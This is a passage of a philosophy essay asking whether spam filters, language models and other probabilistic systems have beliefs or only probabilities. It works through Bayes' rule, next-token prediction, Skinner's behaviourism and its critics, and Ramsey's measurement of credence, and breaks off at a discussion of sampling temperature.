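# Do Bayesian and statistical learning systems have beliefs, or only probabilities?

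## Beliefs, credences and three kinds of probability

Bayesian and statistical learning systems assign probabilities and adjust them to fit data. A spam filter, for example, uses mail that a user has already sorted to estimate how likely a new message is to be junk. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Many cognitive scientists similarly describe the human brain as combining prior expectations with sensory evidence. People commonly say that all of these "think" and "believe" things. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether such talk is ever literally true of the machines, and about whether it is useful even when it isn't.

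The idea that a probability might be a belief predates learning machines. The philosopher Michael Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, traces the mathematics to Thomas Bayes, whose work on probability appeared in 1763, and its modern form to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who reached it independently in the early twentieth century. Ramsey and de Finetti sharply distinguished objective chance from subjective probability, which earlier writers had tended to conflate. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 30% of the time, but Mary thinks it is fair. The objective chance of heads is 0.3, which is a fact about the coin, while Mary's subjective probability is 0.5, which is a fact about her. It is just as easy with a machine to lose track of what a given probability describes.

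### Belief and credence

To believe something is to believe *that* something is so. What follows the "that" is a proposition, which is roughly whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. In formal work, philosophers often treat a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains. Sets are easy to combine and assign probabilities to, but this treatment can't distinguish between sentences that are true in exactly the same situations. "It will be sunny" and "it will not be not sunny" become one proposition, so nobody can believe the first to degree 0.55 and the second to some other degree. Worse, all mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 has the same content as the belief that the cosine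 of 0 is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) calls that result absurd, and few philosophers have accepted the usual way around it. This is a problem for any system that responds to wording, since it may well treat two versions of the same proposition differently.

A belief is an intentional state, meaning a state that is about something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, philosophers use "intentionality" for the power of minds to represent things, and hopes and fears have it as much as intentions do. A desire for tea is also an intentional state, but it differs from a belief in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes as direction of fit. A belief is supposed to conform to the world, whereas the world is supposed to conform to a desire.

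Full belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true, with no degree attached. People can believe something without thinking about it at the time, as most adults believe that they have heads but seldom reflect on it. According to *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), the common feature of such beliefs is their role in producing action, because someone who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true.

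People also hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Philosophers call the degree of belief in a proposition a credence, and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences are traditionally measured by bets. If Sophia will pay at most $0.75 for a ticket that returns $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed, her credence that the restaurant is open is 0.75. The measure is rough. Sophia might stake $5.50 against $4.50 on tomorrow's sunshine but refuse to stake $550,000 against $450,000, even though she thinks sunshine is equally likely in both cases. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* repeats a well-known counterexample from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in which a Zen monk gazes at Mount Everest and has views about which mountain it is, but is so indifferent to all outcomes that no bet could reveal those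 views. If such a monk is possible, having a credence is not the same as being disposed to act on it.

A set of credences is coherent when it obeys the rules of probability. No credence falls below 0 or above 1, a proposition that is true in every possible case gets 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible things will happen is the sum of the credences in each. People often break these rules. Jackson reports that the philosophers who introduced the term took credences to be coherent by definition, and that many early discussions left unclear whether credences belonged to actual people or to models of ideally rational agents. According to Jackson, most philosophers in the field now regard credences as real states of real people and allow them to be vague and incoherent. Nobody has settled whether credences belong to actual machines or only to idealized models of them.

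### How high must a credence be?

If belief comes in degrees, full belief may just be a high degree of belief. Paul Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* distinguishes two claims, both of which Richard Foley put into their current form. On the Threshold View, to believe a proposition is to have a credence in it above some threshold. On the Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe a proposition just in case it is rational to have a credence in it above the threshold. Writers often call both claims the Lockean thesis. Since the Threshold View implies the Lockean thesis, an objection to the thesis also threatens the view. There is no agreed threshold for either, except that it is above one half.

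The lottery problem shows why it is difficult to tie rational belief to a credence threshold. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, the rational credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999. If the threshold is 0.99, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If someone who may rationally believe each of several things may also believe them all together, then it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose, even though everyone knows that one will win. Raising the threshold does not help, because a large enough lottery creates the same problem for any threshold below 1.

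One way out is to deny that rationally believing each of several claims always makes it rational to believe their conjunction. There is good reason to deny this, because twelve independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only about 0.28, and it would be odd to insist on believing something that is probably false. But this does not solve a second problem, which concerns merely statistical evidence. Many people find it natural to say that someone with a lottery ticket does not believe it will lose, and regards the matter as open, despite a credence of 0.9999. The same person may believe outright that their son is at school, even though their credence in that is much lower. If so, the size of the credence cannot separate belief from non-belief in these cases. A spam filter has only statistical evidence, and Silva notes a dispute over whether such evidence is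 never enough for rational belief or only sometimes falls short.

Other philosophers set the threshold at 1, which leaves very little for a fallible person to believe. Richard Jeffrey gave up full belief altogether. Dualists hold that belief and credence are separate attitudes, neither reducible to the other. On another view, credences are themselves full beliefs with probability as part of their content, so a high credence in snow is a belief that it will *probably* snow. Jackson mentions an objection that bears on animals and simple machines, which is that a creature without any concept of probability might still be more confident of one thing than of another. Anyone who infers "the system believes it" from "the system assigns this a probability of 0.99" is therefore taking a side on a question that philosophers have not resolved even for people.

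### Bayes' rule in a spam filter

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence has come in:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

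Take an imaginary filter that starts with a prior of 0.4 that any message is spam. In the mail it has processed, the word "prize" occurs in 20% of spam and in 1% of other messages. A new message arrives with "prize" in it. In counts, 1,000 messages would include 400 spam messages, 80 of them with the word, and 600 others, 6 of them with the word. Of the 86 messages that contain "prize", 80 are spam:

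P(spam | "prize") = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.08 / 0.086 ≈ 0.93

This filter's designers consider a lost letter much worse than an unwanted advertisement, so they set it to delete a message only when the posterior is above 0.95. The posterior for this message is not above that threshold, so the message stays in the inbox.

Working filters are not much more complicated. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes one he built from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others. It counts how often each word occurs in each group and uses the counts to give the word a spam probability. For a new message, it picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines those probabilities into one. If the result is above 0.9, the filter treats the message as spam. Graham preferred this to earlier filters that gave points for suspicious features.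 He argued that nobody, including the developer, could tell what a "score" meant, whereas a probability has a definite meaning even when it is wrong.

Graham's program complicates that claim because he doubled all the counts from the good pile to protect innocent mail, which lowers every word's spam probability. In the imaginary filter, the posterior is the estimate and the cut-off provides the caution, whereas Graham built some of the caution into the probability itself. If his filter's number is a degree of belief, it also partly reflects what its designer wanted.

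Graham is inconsistent about putting quotation marks around "know" when he describes his filters. He uses them when he writes that the filters "know" the addresses of trusted senders. A few paragraphs later, he omits them when he writes that Bayesian filters "know precisely how much more" damning a misspelled obscenity is than the ordinary word.

### Represented, output and modelling probabilities

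The example of the "prize" message involves two probabilities. The filter assigns a probability of 0.93 to the message being spam, then compares that number with the cut-off. This is a represented probability, which a system itself assigns to some state of the world and uses in its processing. The probability that the filter deletes the message is 0. This is an output probability, the chance that a system produces a given response in given circumstances.

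The represented probability and the output probability are not reliable guides to each other. A message with a posterior of 0.10 and the "prize" message, with 0.93, get the same treatment, so an observer who saw only deletions could not tell them apart. A small change in the represented probability can also completely change the output probability. Raising the prior from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the posterior for "prize" by only about two hundredths, from 0.93 to just over 0.952, but the output probability jumps from 0 to 1.

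The cut-off also makes the filter resemble a small model of the Threshold View, with deletion in place of belief. Suppose that 100 messages score 0.96 each. The filter deletes all of them, though its scores imply that about four are not spam. No contradiction arises, because the program never combines the hundred verdicts. A person who believed of each message that it was spam would be under some pressure to conclude that all of them were. The lottery problem arises only for a system that draws conclusions from its verdicts.

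A modelling probability appears only in an outside theorist's description of a system. Before he tried statistics, Graham wrote spam filters out of simple rules, and he reports that checking for the word "click" would catch 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. An analyst could describe such a rule as a Bayesian filter. With the prior of 0.4 from the imaginary case, Bayes' rule gives a message containing "click" a 0.98 probability of being spam, and the analyst could say that the program deletes the message because 0.98 is above its threshold. This description would predict every deletion correctly, even though the program contains no probabilities.

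It is easy to tell whether a spam filter represents probabilities, because anyone can read its program. It is harder to tell with brains and with large neural networks, such as language models. The test has to be whether some internal state varies with the probability and whether later processing depends on that state. Searching for a written number would not settle the question. Rescorla points out that a system can assign a probability of 0.6 to a hypothesis without containing a numeral for 0.6, and usually must, since there may be infinitely many hypotheses, too many to list. Current theories of how a brain might do this suppose that states of nerve cells encode the probabilities implicitly.

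Even a represented probability may fall short of being a credence. Rescorla adds that an agent can have a credence of 0.6 that the racehorse Seabiscuit will win only if the agent can represent the possibility that Seabiscuit wins. It is doubtful how far the spam filter meets this condition, since its number concerns spam only because a user sorted the earlier messages into two piles. Another question is whose credence a represented probability would be. In Bayesian theories of vision, the perceptual system combines a prior (for instance, that light comes from overhead) with signals from the eye. The person who sees does not carry out this calculation and has no access to it. If these theories are right, some probabilities represented in a person's head are not that person's degrees of belief, at least in the ordinary sense.

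### How a language model predicts the next token

Graham remarked that a filter based on pairs of words would in effect be a Markov-chain text generator running in reverse. Such a generator picks each word according to how often it followed the previous word in a sample of text. A language model also produces text from learned statistics, but it uses far more than one preceding word, and its statistics are not a table of counts.

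Developers first cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

The results are all positive and add up to 1. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text. If the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gave "Paris" only 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. An algorithm works out how each of the network's weights contributed to the penalty and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over a very large number of these steps, the probabilities come to match the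 patterns of the text. Developers usually train the model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers, but it still outputs a set of probabilities over tokens.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model for the next draw. If "Paris" has a next-token probability of 0.9, the program will print "Paris" about nine times in ten. The next-token probability is therefore an output probability, the chance of a response. Many programs sharpen the distribution before drawing from it, or always take the top token, much as the filter applies a cut-off. These steps change the probabilities, but they are still the chances of a response.

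The 0.9 is the probability of one word at one position in the text, not a credence of 0.9 that Paris is the capital of France. That proposition could be expressed in many other words. If the sentence began with "My little brother always gets this wrong and says that", the probability of "Paris" might well drop, though nothing about France would have changed. The network may still compute something like a represented probability on the way to its output. In the filter, a programmer wrote that quantity in deliberately and could point to the line of code. But no developer writes a variable for the probability that Paris is the capital of France into a language model, so if there is one, training produced it and researchers have to find it.

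### Two questions and the evidence for each

Whether such systems have beliefs is a separate question from whether saying so improves anyone's predictions or explanations. Realists about a model hold that its beliefs or credences are real states of the system, while instrumentalists hold that they are only tools for predicting it. Some instrumentalists about human belief deny that beliefs exist but still find the word useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that milder instrumentalists think beliefs are real in the way the equator is. There is no stripe on the ground, but it is true and informative to say that a country lies on the equator. Saying that Graham's filter has beliefs fairly clearly doesn't help, because its formula is short and anyone can calculate what it will do without the word. Nobody can work out by hand what a network with billions of weights will do, so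 the word might be a useful shorthand there.

Whether these systems have beliefs depends on what beliefs are, which is disputed. Representationalists hold that a believer must have something inside that stands for the proposition and plays the right part in reasoning and action. Dispositionalists look to the pattern of actual and possible behaviour. Their case rests on examples such as Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes tax returns are due on April 15, whatever is going on inside his head. B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist psychologist, went further and treated belief as a probability of action, or an output probability. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as rational and giving it beliefs and desires, also starts from behaviour. An awkward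 case for representationalists is a chess computer that nearly always brings its queen out early, although none of its stored instructions amounts to "get the queen out early". If that pattern were enough for a belief, belief would not require an inner representation.

Philosophical argument can establish what would count as a belief, and so which measurements are worth making, but not that a particular system has beliefs. Experiments on people bear on whether the brain carries represented probabilities or whether the numbers are only modelling probabilities in psychologists' theories. They matter here because people are the one case where nearly everyone agrees there are beliefs. Arguments from how developers train a language model concern what its numbers are probabilities of. Tests of models' answers and choices can show whether a coherent set of credences fits a model's behaviour and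 predicts what it will do next. That largely answers both questions for a dispositionalist but leaves the first open for a representationalist. Studies of a network's internal states bear directly on the representationalist's question. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but to find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes.

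## Belief as a probability of action: Skinner, his critics and Ramsey

B. F. Skinner (1904–90) was the most prominent advocate of behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology is the science of behaviour and should explain it without appeal to events in the mind. Skinner (1971) wrote in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* that when an argument or experience is said to change someone's beliefs, preferences or opinions, "what is changed in each case is a probability of action." A probability of action is an output probability. If a belief is nothing more than that, anyone who can count a machine's responses can measure its beliefs.

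### Reinforcement and the strength of a response

Skinner's account starts from reinforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* explains it with a hungry rat in a chamber with a lever and a light. If food appears when the rat presses the lever with the light on, the rat becomes more likely to press it the next time it is hungry and the light is on. The food reinforces the pressing, and a series of such episodes makes up the rat's learning history. This explanation does not assume that the rat is clever or knows what levers do. Daniel Dennett, who became one of Skinner's sharpest critics, thought this was a merit. Dennett (1974) compared such explanations with Darwin's, which explain apparent purpose in nature by a process that has no purpose.

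In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) extended the account to speech. A child who says "Candy!" and gets candy becomes more likely to say it again, especially after some time without candy. Skinner's basic datum was the probability that a response will occur at a given time, which he called its strength. Since nobody can observe a probability directly, he inferred it from the energy and speed of a response and from whether the speaker repeated it. He described a child of thirteen months who had learned to say "light". An adult showed the child a light and asked what it was. The child said nothing for at least a minute, turned to a toy, and then said the word clearly. Skinner took such a long delay as a sign that the response was still weak.

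These signs don't always agree, as Skinner admitted. A pupil who has half forgotten an answer may hesitate, grow uncomfortable, and then blurt it out loudly. The delay suggests a weak response, but the volume suggests a strong one. People also speak loudly because a listener is deaf or far away. Behaviourists still argue about whether "strength" names anything beyond these measurements, and some want to abandon the word.

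### Cheese, cooks and floors

In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner defines belief by strength of response. He writes that a person's belief that there is cheese in the icebox is "a function of, or identical with" their tendency to go to the icebox when hungry for cheese, other things being equal. Their belief that there is a solid table in front of them varies with their tendency to reach for it and put things on it. Finding the icebox empty soon dispels the first belief, and spending time in a house of mirrors may weaken the second.

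Skinner treats belief in what other people say in much the same way. A listener believes a speaker to the extent that the listener tends to act on the speaker's words, which depends on how acting on them has turned out before. When a cook calls "Dinner!", a listener who has often found a meal on the table will go and sit down, and may already be salivating. If the cook has burned the meat and calls in a faint voice, the listener may walk more slowly and with a drier mouth. Listeners also believe a non-expert who reliably stops talking when he doesn't know the subject. Skinner adds that a therapist can increase a patient's belief by opening with obviously true remarks, after which the patient reacts strongly to claims that would otherwise have had little effect.

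Skinner's account does not distinguish believing the cook, which is an attitude to a speaker, from believing that dinner is ready, which is an attitude to a proposition. A guest may also trust the cook completely, believe that dinner is ready, and still stay in his chair because he has already eaten.

*Beyond Freedom and Dignity* applies the same idea to floors. Someone who has often crossed a floor without mishap will cross it readily again, and may report feeling confident that it will hold. Skinner regards this feeling as a by-product that does not explain the walking. Words can have the same effect as experience. A person who often walks on frozen lakes learns to walk confidently where others are walking, or where people say the ice is safe, and cautiously elsewhere. A single assurance can then change how the person walks. The person may have forgotten the training that gave such assurances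 their power, so the change seems to come from an inner event, a change of mind.

This is a plausible account of why people trust assurances. But suppose that a skater hears at breakfast that the north shore is safe and does not go there until the evening. Something about her must be different all day, even while she is doing unrelated things. Skinner accepted that "something is done today which affects the behavior of the organism tomorrow", as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him, and left it to neuroscience to find out what. A representationalist would say that this lasting change is the belief, or at least what makes it true that she has one.

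### Does Skinner reduce belief or replace it?

Skinner may be reducing beliefs to tendencies to act. On that reading, beliefs exist, and it is often true that Anna believes there is cheese in the icebox. Or he may be replacing belief, treating talk of beliefs as an outdated and faulty theory that psychologists should drop in favour of talk about probabilities. Behaviourists have done both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and Skinner's own wording fits both readings.

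"A function of, or identical with" is ambiguous. A taxi fare is a function of distance, but it is not a distance. Likewise, if belief is only a function of the tendency to act, it could be something other than that tendency. In 1971 Skinner listed beliefs among the "possessions of autonomous man", an inner agent he wanted to abolish, and wrote that when people's choices change "we do not change something called a preference". That sounds like a proposal to replace belief, but in the same chapter he wrote that people build "belief" when they make an action more probable by reinforcing it. He put the word in quotation marks, much as Graham did when he wrote that his spam filters "know" things. Three years later, in *About Behaviorism*, Skinner said that mental terms that psychologists cannot eliminate can be "translated into behavior", again using quotation marks.

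Dennett (1978), in *Skinner skinned*, a chapter of *Brainstorms*, argues that Skinner wavered because he never settled what was wrong with mental terms. Skinner's Harvard colleague W. V. Quine wanted to keep such terms out of science because he thought nobody could translate them into the language of physical science. Skinner thought they could be translated and gave many examples. But if "Tom believes the floor is solid" can be accurately translated into behavioural terms, it is as acceptable to science as its translation, and there is no obvious reason to ban it.

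Skinner's 1957 account of belief reads best as a reduction, and his 1971 remarks about preference as a replacement. On both views, beliefs do not explain actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a person who believes he has a dental appointment at two o'clock. If the belief is a set of tendencies that includes turning up at two, it cannot also be a separate cause of his turning up. According to Dennett, Skinner also thought that all explanations by belief were empty, like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. Dennett rejects this charge. It is empty to say that Tom is on the uptown bus because he has an affinity for uptown buses, but it is informative to say that he wants to go to Macy's, a department store, and believes it is uptown, and this would let an observer predict what he will do if he learns that Macy's has moved.

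### The missing desire

Even if belief is only behaviour, it is hard to say which behaviour. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm objected in 1957 that attempts to describe a belief in purely behavioural terms nearly always use another mental term. We can infer from a person's arrival at the dentist's at two that he believes he has an appointment, but only if we assume he wants to keep it. Someone afraid of drills might have the same belief and stay away. Peter Geach made the same objection in *Mental Acts*, also published in 1957. His example was Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the market place at Uttoxeter. If Johnson stood there bareheaded as a shower approached, an observer would have to know that he wished to do penance to recognise this as the behaviour of a man who expected rain.

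Two people with the same credence can have very different output probabilities. Suppose both have a credence of 0.3 that it will rain, and both count carrying an umbrella as a loss of 1 unit of utility. The first person counts getting wet as a loss of 5, so her expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. This is more than 1, so she takes it. The second counts getting wet as a loss of only 2, so his expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and he leaves the umbrella behind. The output probability of carrying an umbrella is therefore 1 for her and 0 for him.

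A person of this kind carries the umbrella when their credence in rain is above the disutility of carrying it divided by the disutility of getting wet. This threshold is 0.2 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. Credence and threshold can change independently. If the second person hears a worse forecast and his credence rises to 0.45, his belief has changed, but he still leaves the umbrella at home. If he buys suede shoes that raise the disutility of getting wet to 5, he takes the umbrella, although he thinks rain no more likely than before. An observer who sees two strangers with umbrellas cannot tell whether they expect rain or are worried about their shoes.

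Skinner's definition does have a place for desire, since it refers to what people do "when we are hungry for cheese". In his system, hunger can be deprivation rather than a mental state, and an experimenter measures it by how long an animal has gone without food. This works quite well for a rat, but it is much less clear what deprivation would distinguish the two umbrella owners, or Johnson from someone who had forgotten his hat. The words "other things being equal" also have to cover many other beliefs. A man who is hungry for cheese and believes there is some in the icebox will still not go there if he thinks the icebox is locked or the cheese is poisoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a behaviourist might have to translate a large set of mental terms all at once. That may be possible, but then no single probability of action can be identified with the belief.

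### What to do when a robber asks for your wallet

Skinner could answer that the two umbrella owners have different histories. Dennett's best-known objection is about actions that seem to have no suitable history. He imagines that a robber with a gun demands his wallet. This has never happened to him before, so nothing can have reinforced handing it over, yet he sensibly does so. Skinner has to say that the response belongs to some more general kind that past events did reinforce, and Dennett asks which kind. He has no practice in emptying his pockets for women with bombs either. If people have threatened him before, they were probably annoyed by something he had said, and apologising worked, but he does not apologise to the robber.

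Handing over the wallet is appropriate because Dennett wants to stay alive, thinks the robber may shoot him, and values his life more than his money. The same beliefs and desires would lead him to give up his watch if the robber asked for that instead. If the gun were obviously a toy, the same desires would lead him to run. Nobody could group these actions together from a list of past responses without already knowing what the actions were for.

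The example of the frozen lake gives a Skinnerian a partial reply. People who have never met a robber have still heard warnings about robbers, seen them in films and spent years learning to respond to what other people say. That history must have some effect. But the Skinnerian has claimed only that some history lies behind the victim's action, without specifying which. This would fit whatever the victim did, so it predicts nothing. Skinner complained in 1971 that mental explanations hide the events that shaped a person, but appealing to a history that nobody has described is no more informative here.

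Dennett also thinks Skinner was partly right. Skinner objected to explaining someone's actions by a little man inside the head, whose own actions nobody explains. Dennett agrees, and argues that explanations by belief and desire leave a similar gap, because they presuppose that the person is rational. Tom's wish to go to Macy's and his belief that it is uptown explain why he is on the bus only if he is rational enough to combine them. Psychology is supposed to explain rationality, so its final explanations cannot rely on beliefs and desires. On Dennett's reading, Skinner concluded that psychologists should not use these terms at all. Dennett replies that geneticists worked successfully with genes for years when a gene was merely whatever transmits a heritable trait. His own theory of belief grew out of the thought that psychologists may likewise use "belief" provisionally until somebody explains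 the mechanism.

### Chomsky's review and the behaviourists' replies

The most famous attack on Skinner came from the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959). *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* describes the aim of Skinner's book as predicting and controlling speech by observing and changing the speaker's physical surroundings. Skinner's terms for this, including "stimulus", "reinforcement" and "deprivation", had a reasonably clear meaning in animal experiments, but Chomsky argued that they lost it when Skinner applied them to conversation.

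Chomsky gives the example of a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting control the response. But if the person had said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, Skinner would have to say that a different property was in control, and he could identify it only after hearing the remark. In the rat's chamber, by contrast, the experimenter knows that the light is on before the rat does anything. Chomsky also criticized Skinner's measures of response strength. A visitor who admires a painting may look at it in silence and then murmur "beautiful" once. By Skinner's measures, this slow, quiet response is weak, though it may express more admiration than a shout. Chomsky also anticipated Dennett's robber, joking that on Skinner's account people would respond properly to "Your money or your life" only if they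 had been killed before.

He also argued that reinforcement cannot explain how children learn so much language so quickly from so little evidence. By the age of four or five, they can produce and understand sentences they have never heard, and adults do not reward them word by word. Chomsky concluded that people must be born with much of the structure that makes this possible.

Only some of this counts against Skinner's account of belief. The argument about children concerns how people acquire their tendencies to speak, so someone could accept all of it, including innate grammar, and still hold that a belief is a tendency to act. The argument about the painting is a more serious problem, because Skinner defined the strength of a response as its probability in specified circumstances. If nobody can specify the circumstances until the response has occurred, the probability is not well defined.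 Chomsky (1971), in his review of *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, called Skinner's science of human behaviour "quite vacuous".

Some behaviourists thought that the 1959 review had settled less than people supposed. In *Skinner's Verbal Behavior I*, U. T. Place (1981) guessed that for every reader of Skinner's book there were at least a dozen people who had read only the review and concluded that Skinner could have nothing to contribute. Place thought that beliefs are dispositions to behave, but he wanted to keep belief reports out of scientific psychology. *Conceptual analysis and the behaviourist repudiation of mentalism* gives his reason, which is that such reports explain what people do by quoting what they have said or might be expected to say. Thomas Place (2022), in *Understanding the Types of Language in Behavioural Science*, restates the view that the sentence after "believes that"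 works like a quotation. If that is correct, "Tom believes that Macy's is uptown" in effect attributes a sentence to Tom. This account suits Tom's belief about a department store better than a rat's belief about its lever, because a rat cannot say anything about the lever.

The point about quotation is connected to a difficulty for any translation of belief into behaviour. Gordon Foxall (2008), in *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, repeats an example about Oedipus, who intentionally married Jocasta but did not intentionally marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. A film of the wedding would show a man marrying Jocasta and a man marrying his mother equally well, so a description of his movements leaves out how he thought of the bride. A behaviourist can also ask what Oedipus would do if a messenger told him who she was. His reaction would distinguish believing that he was marrying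 Jocasta from believing that he was marrying his mother, but this test relies on his response to a sentence and assumes that he does not want to marry his mother.

Foxall is sympathetic to behaviourism and accepts that Skinner's approach can predict and influence behaviour, in the laboratory and to some extent in everyday economic life. But he thinks it fails to explain why a person's behaviour is coherent over time, or to give good reasons for preferring one interpretation of a complicated action to another. He observes that behaviourists who meet these problems either start using the language of belief and desire or assume that a suitable learning history exists, an assumption he calls unscientific. He recommends that they keep their experiments and use the language of belief openly. This would be a large concession, because Skinner's purpose was to do without that language.

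### How Ramsey measures belief and desire together

Frank Ramsey had connected belief with action without these difficulties some thirty years before *Verbal Behavior*. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, he rejects the idea that the degree of a belief is the intensity of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. He proposes that the degree of a belief is roughly how far someone is prepared to act on it. He means how the person would act in suitable circumstances, which may never arise, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it.

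Ramsey illustrates this with a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably right and sets off along it. He then sees someone on the far side of a field who could tell him the way. Let p be his credence that he is on the right road, C the cost of going wrong, and f the trouble of crossing the field to ask. If he does not ask, his expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If he does, it is f. At the greatest distance he would be willing to walk, the two are equal, which gives

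p = 1 − f / C

If taking the wrong road would be 10 units worse for a traveller than taking the right one, and he would accept at most 2 units of inconvenience to ask for directions, his credence that he is on the right road is 0.8. A more confident traveller would not walk as far to ask.

The formula works only if the observer already knows C and f, and the umbrella example had the same problem. Ramsey solves it by working out the person's values from her choices as well. He starts with a proposition the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose the first umbrella owner prefers tea to coffee, and someone offers her two gambles. The first gives her tea on heads and coffee on tails, and the second does the reverse. If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first gamble. If she has no preference between them, her credence in heads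 must be one half.

An observer can then use the coin to measure how much she values other things. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so let staying dry with empty hands be worth 0 and getting wet be worth −5. A coin toss between these is worth −2.5, and so is any certain nuisance that she finds as bad as the toss. A toss between that nuisance and staying dry with empty hands is worth −1.25. The observer can keep halving intervals in this way to find the value of any outcome in between, including carrying an umbrella, to whatever accuracy is needed.

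Her credence in rain comes last. The observer looks for a certain nuisance that she finds exactly as bad as going out without the umbrella, which leaves her wet if it rains and dry if it does not. Suppose that its value turns out to be −1.5. Then

−1.5 = p × (−5) + (1 − p) × 0

and p is 0.3. For the second umbrella owner, getting wet is worth −2 and the matching nuisance −0.6, so p is again 0.3. Ramsey's method thus finds the same credence in two people who do opposite things with their umbrellas.

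On Ramsey's account, a credence is a quantity that, together with desire, explains a whole pattern of choices. It is not the probability of any action. Skinner's definition fixes the desire in advance by specifying hunger for cheese. Ramsey treats the desire as unknown too, and gathers enough choices to work out both the credence and the desire.

Ramsey's method assumes that people choose whatever has the highest expected value and that their preferences are orderly. It can't assign consistent values to the drinks for someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Ramsey admitted that the psychology behind the method was not strictly true, but he thought it was close enough to the truth to be useful, as Newton's mechanics is. When the preferences meet his conditions, the resulting credences are coherent. He observed in passing that someone with incoherent credences could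 be drawn into bets that lose money whatever happens. An observer who applies the method to a real person or a machine therefore has to check that the choices fit the theory before drawing conclusions from them.

### Eriksson and Hájek against defining credence by bets

Bruno de Finetti defined a person's credence directly by the bets that the person would accept. Ramsey thought betting was a basically sound but rough measure of belief, because an extra pound matters less to the rich, some people enjoy gambling and others disapprove of it, and the offer of a bet may itself change what someone thinks. For example, if a stranger eagerly offers good odds on a horse, the other person has a reason to doubt that the horse will win.

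In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek rejected three accounts of what a credence is: that it is a disposition to bet, that it is something bets merely measure, and, in a view they trace to Ramsey, that it is whatever fits a person's preferences. The objection to the first two is that people may have reasons to bet, or not to, that are unrelated to what they think likely. Someone may refuse every bet on principle and still be surer of rain than of snow. Their example of a monk gazing at Mount Everest, who has opinions but no preferences, counts against the third as well. Ramsey's method needs at least one pair of outcomes that the person does not value equally, and the monk has no such pair.

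Even when a person has many preferences, they do not settle what her degrees of belief are, because the same choices fit more than one set of numbers, as the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000. A third umbrella owner might have degrees of belief that run from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. If the first owner's degree of belief in rain is 0.3, hers is 3.7. Before weighing her options, she subtracts 1 and divides by 9, so she always makes the same choices as the first owner, though her numbers do not obey the rules of probability. No experiment with choices could show which numbers, if either, are in a person's head. A dispositionalist may reply that there is no further fact to find, because both descriptions fit the same pattern of behaviour, while a representationalist will want to look for one inside the head.

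Eriksson and Hájek conclude that "degree of belief" should be a basic concept of the theory, which philosophers understand through its role in the theory rather than by defining it in other terms. Ramsey's procedure can still be used to estimate the credences of people who have ordinary preferences. But the conclusion counts against the claim that credences consist in such preferences, and even more against any claim that a credence is the probability of one kind of response. How strongly the example of the monk supports this conclusion is open to dispute. Some philosophers doubt that a creature with no preferences could have opinions, and a thought experiment cannot show that such creatures exist.

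### Turning up the temperature of a text generator

Skinner's account of belief as a probability of action seems to fit a language model better than a person. An observer can seldom put a person in exactly the same situation twice, so the probability of a human response is always partly a guess. The observer can run a language model on the same text a thousand times, and the program computes the probability of each next token before drawing one.

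Suppose that a model receives a weather report and a question about whether it will rain, and that only two answers are possible, "yes" with a probability of 0.8 and "no" with 0.2. Most programs that generate text also have a setting, the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. The program divides the network's scores by the temperature T before it turns them into probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

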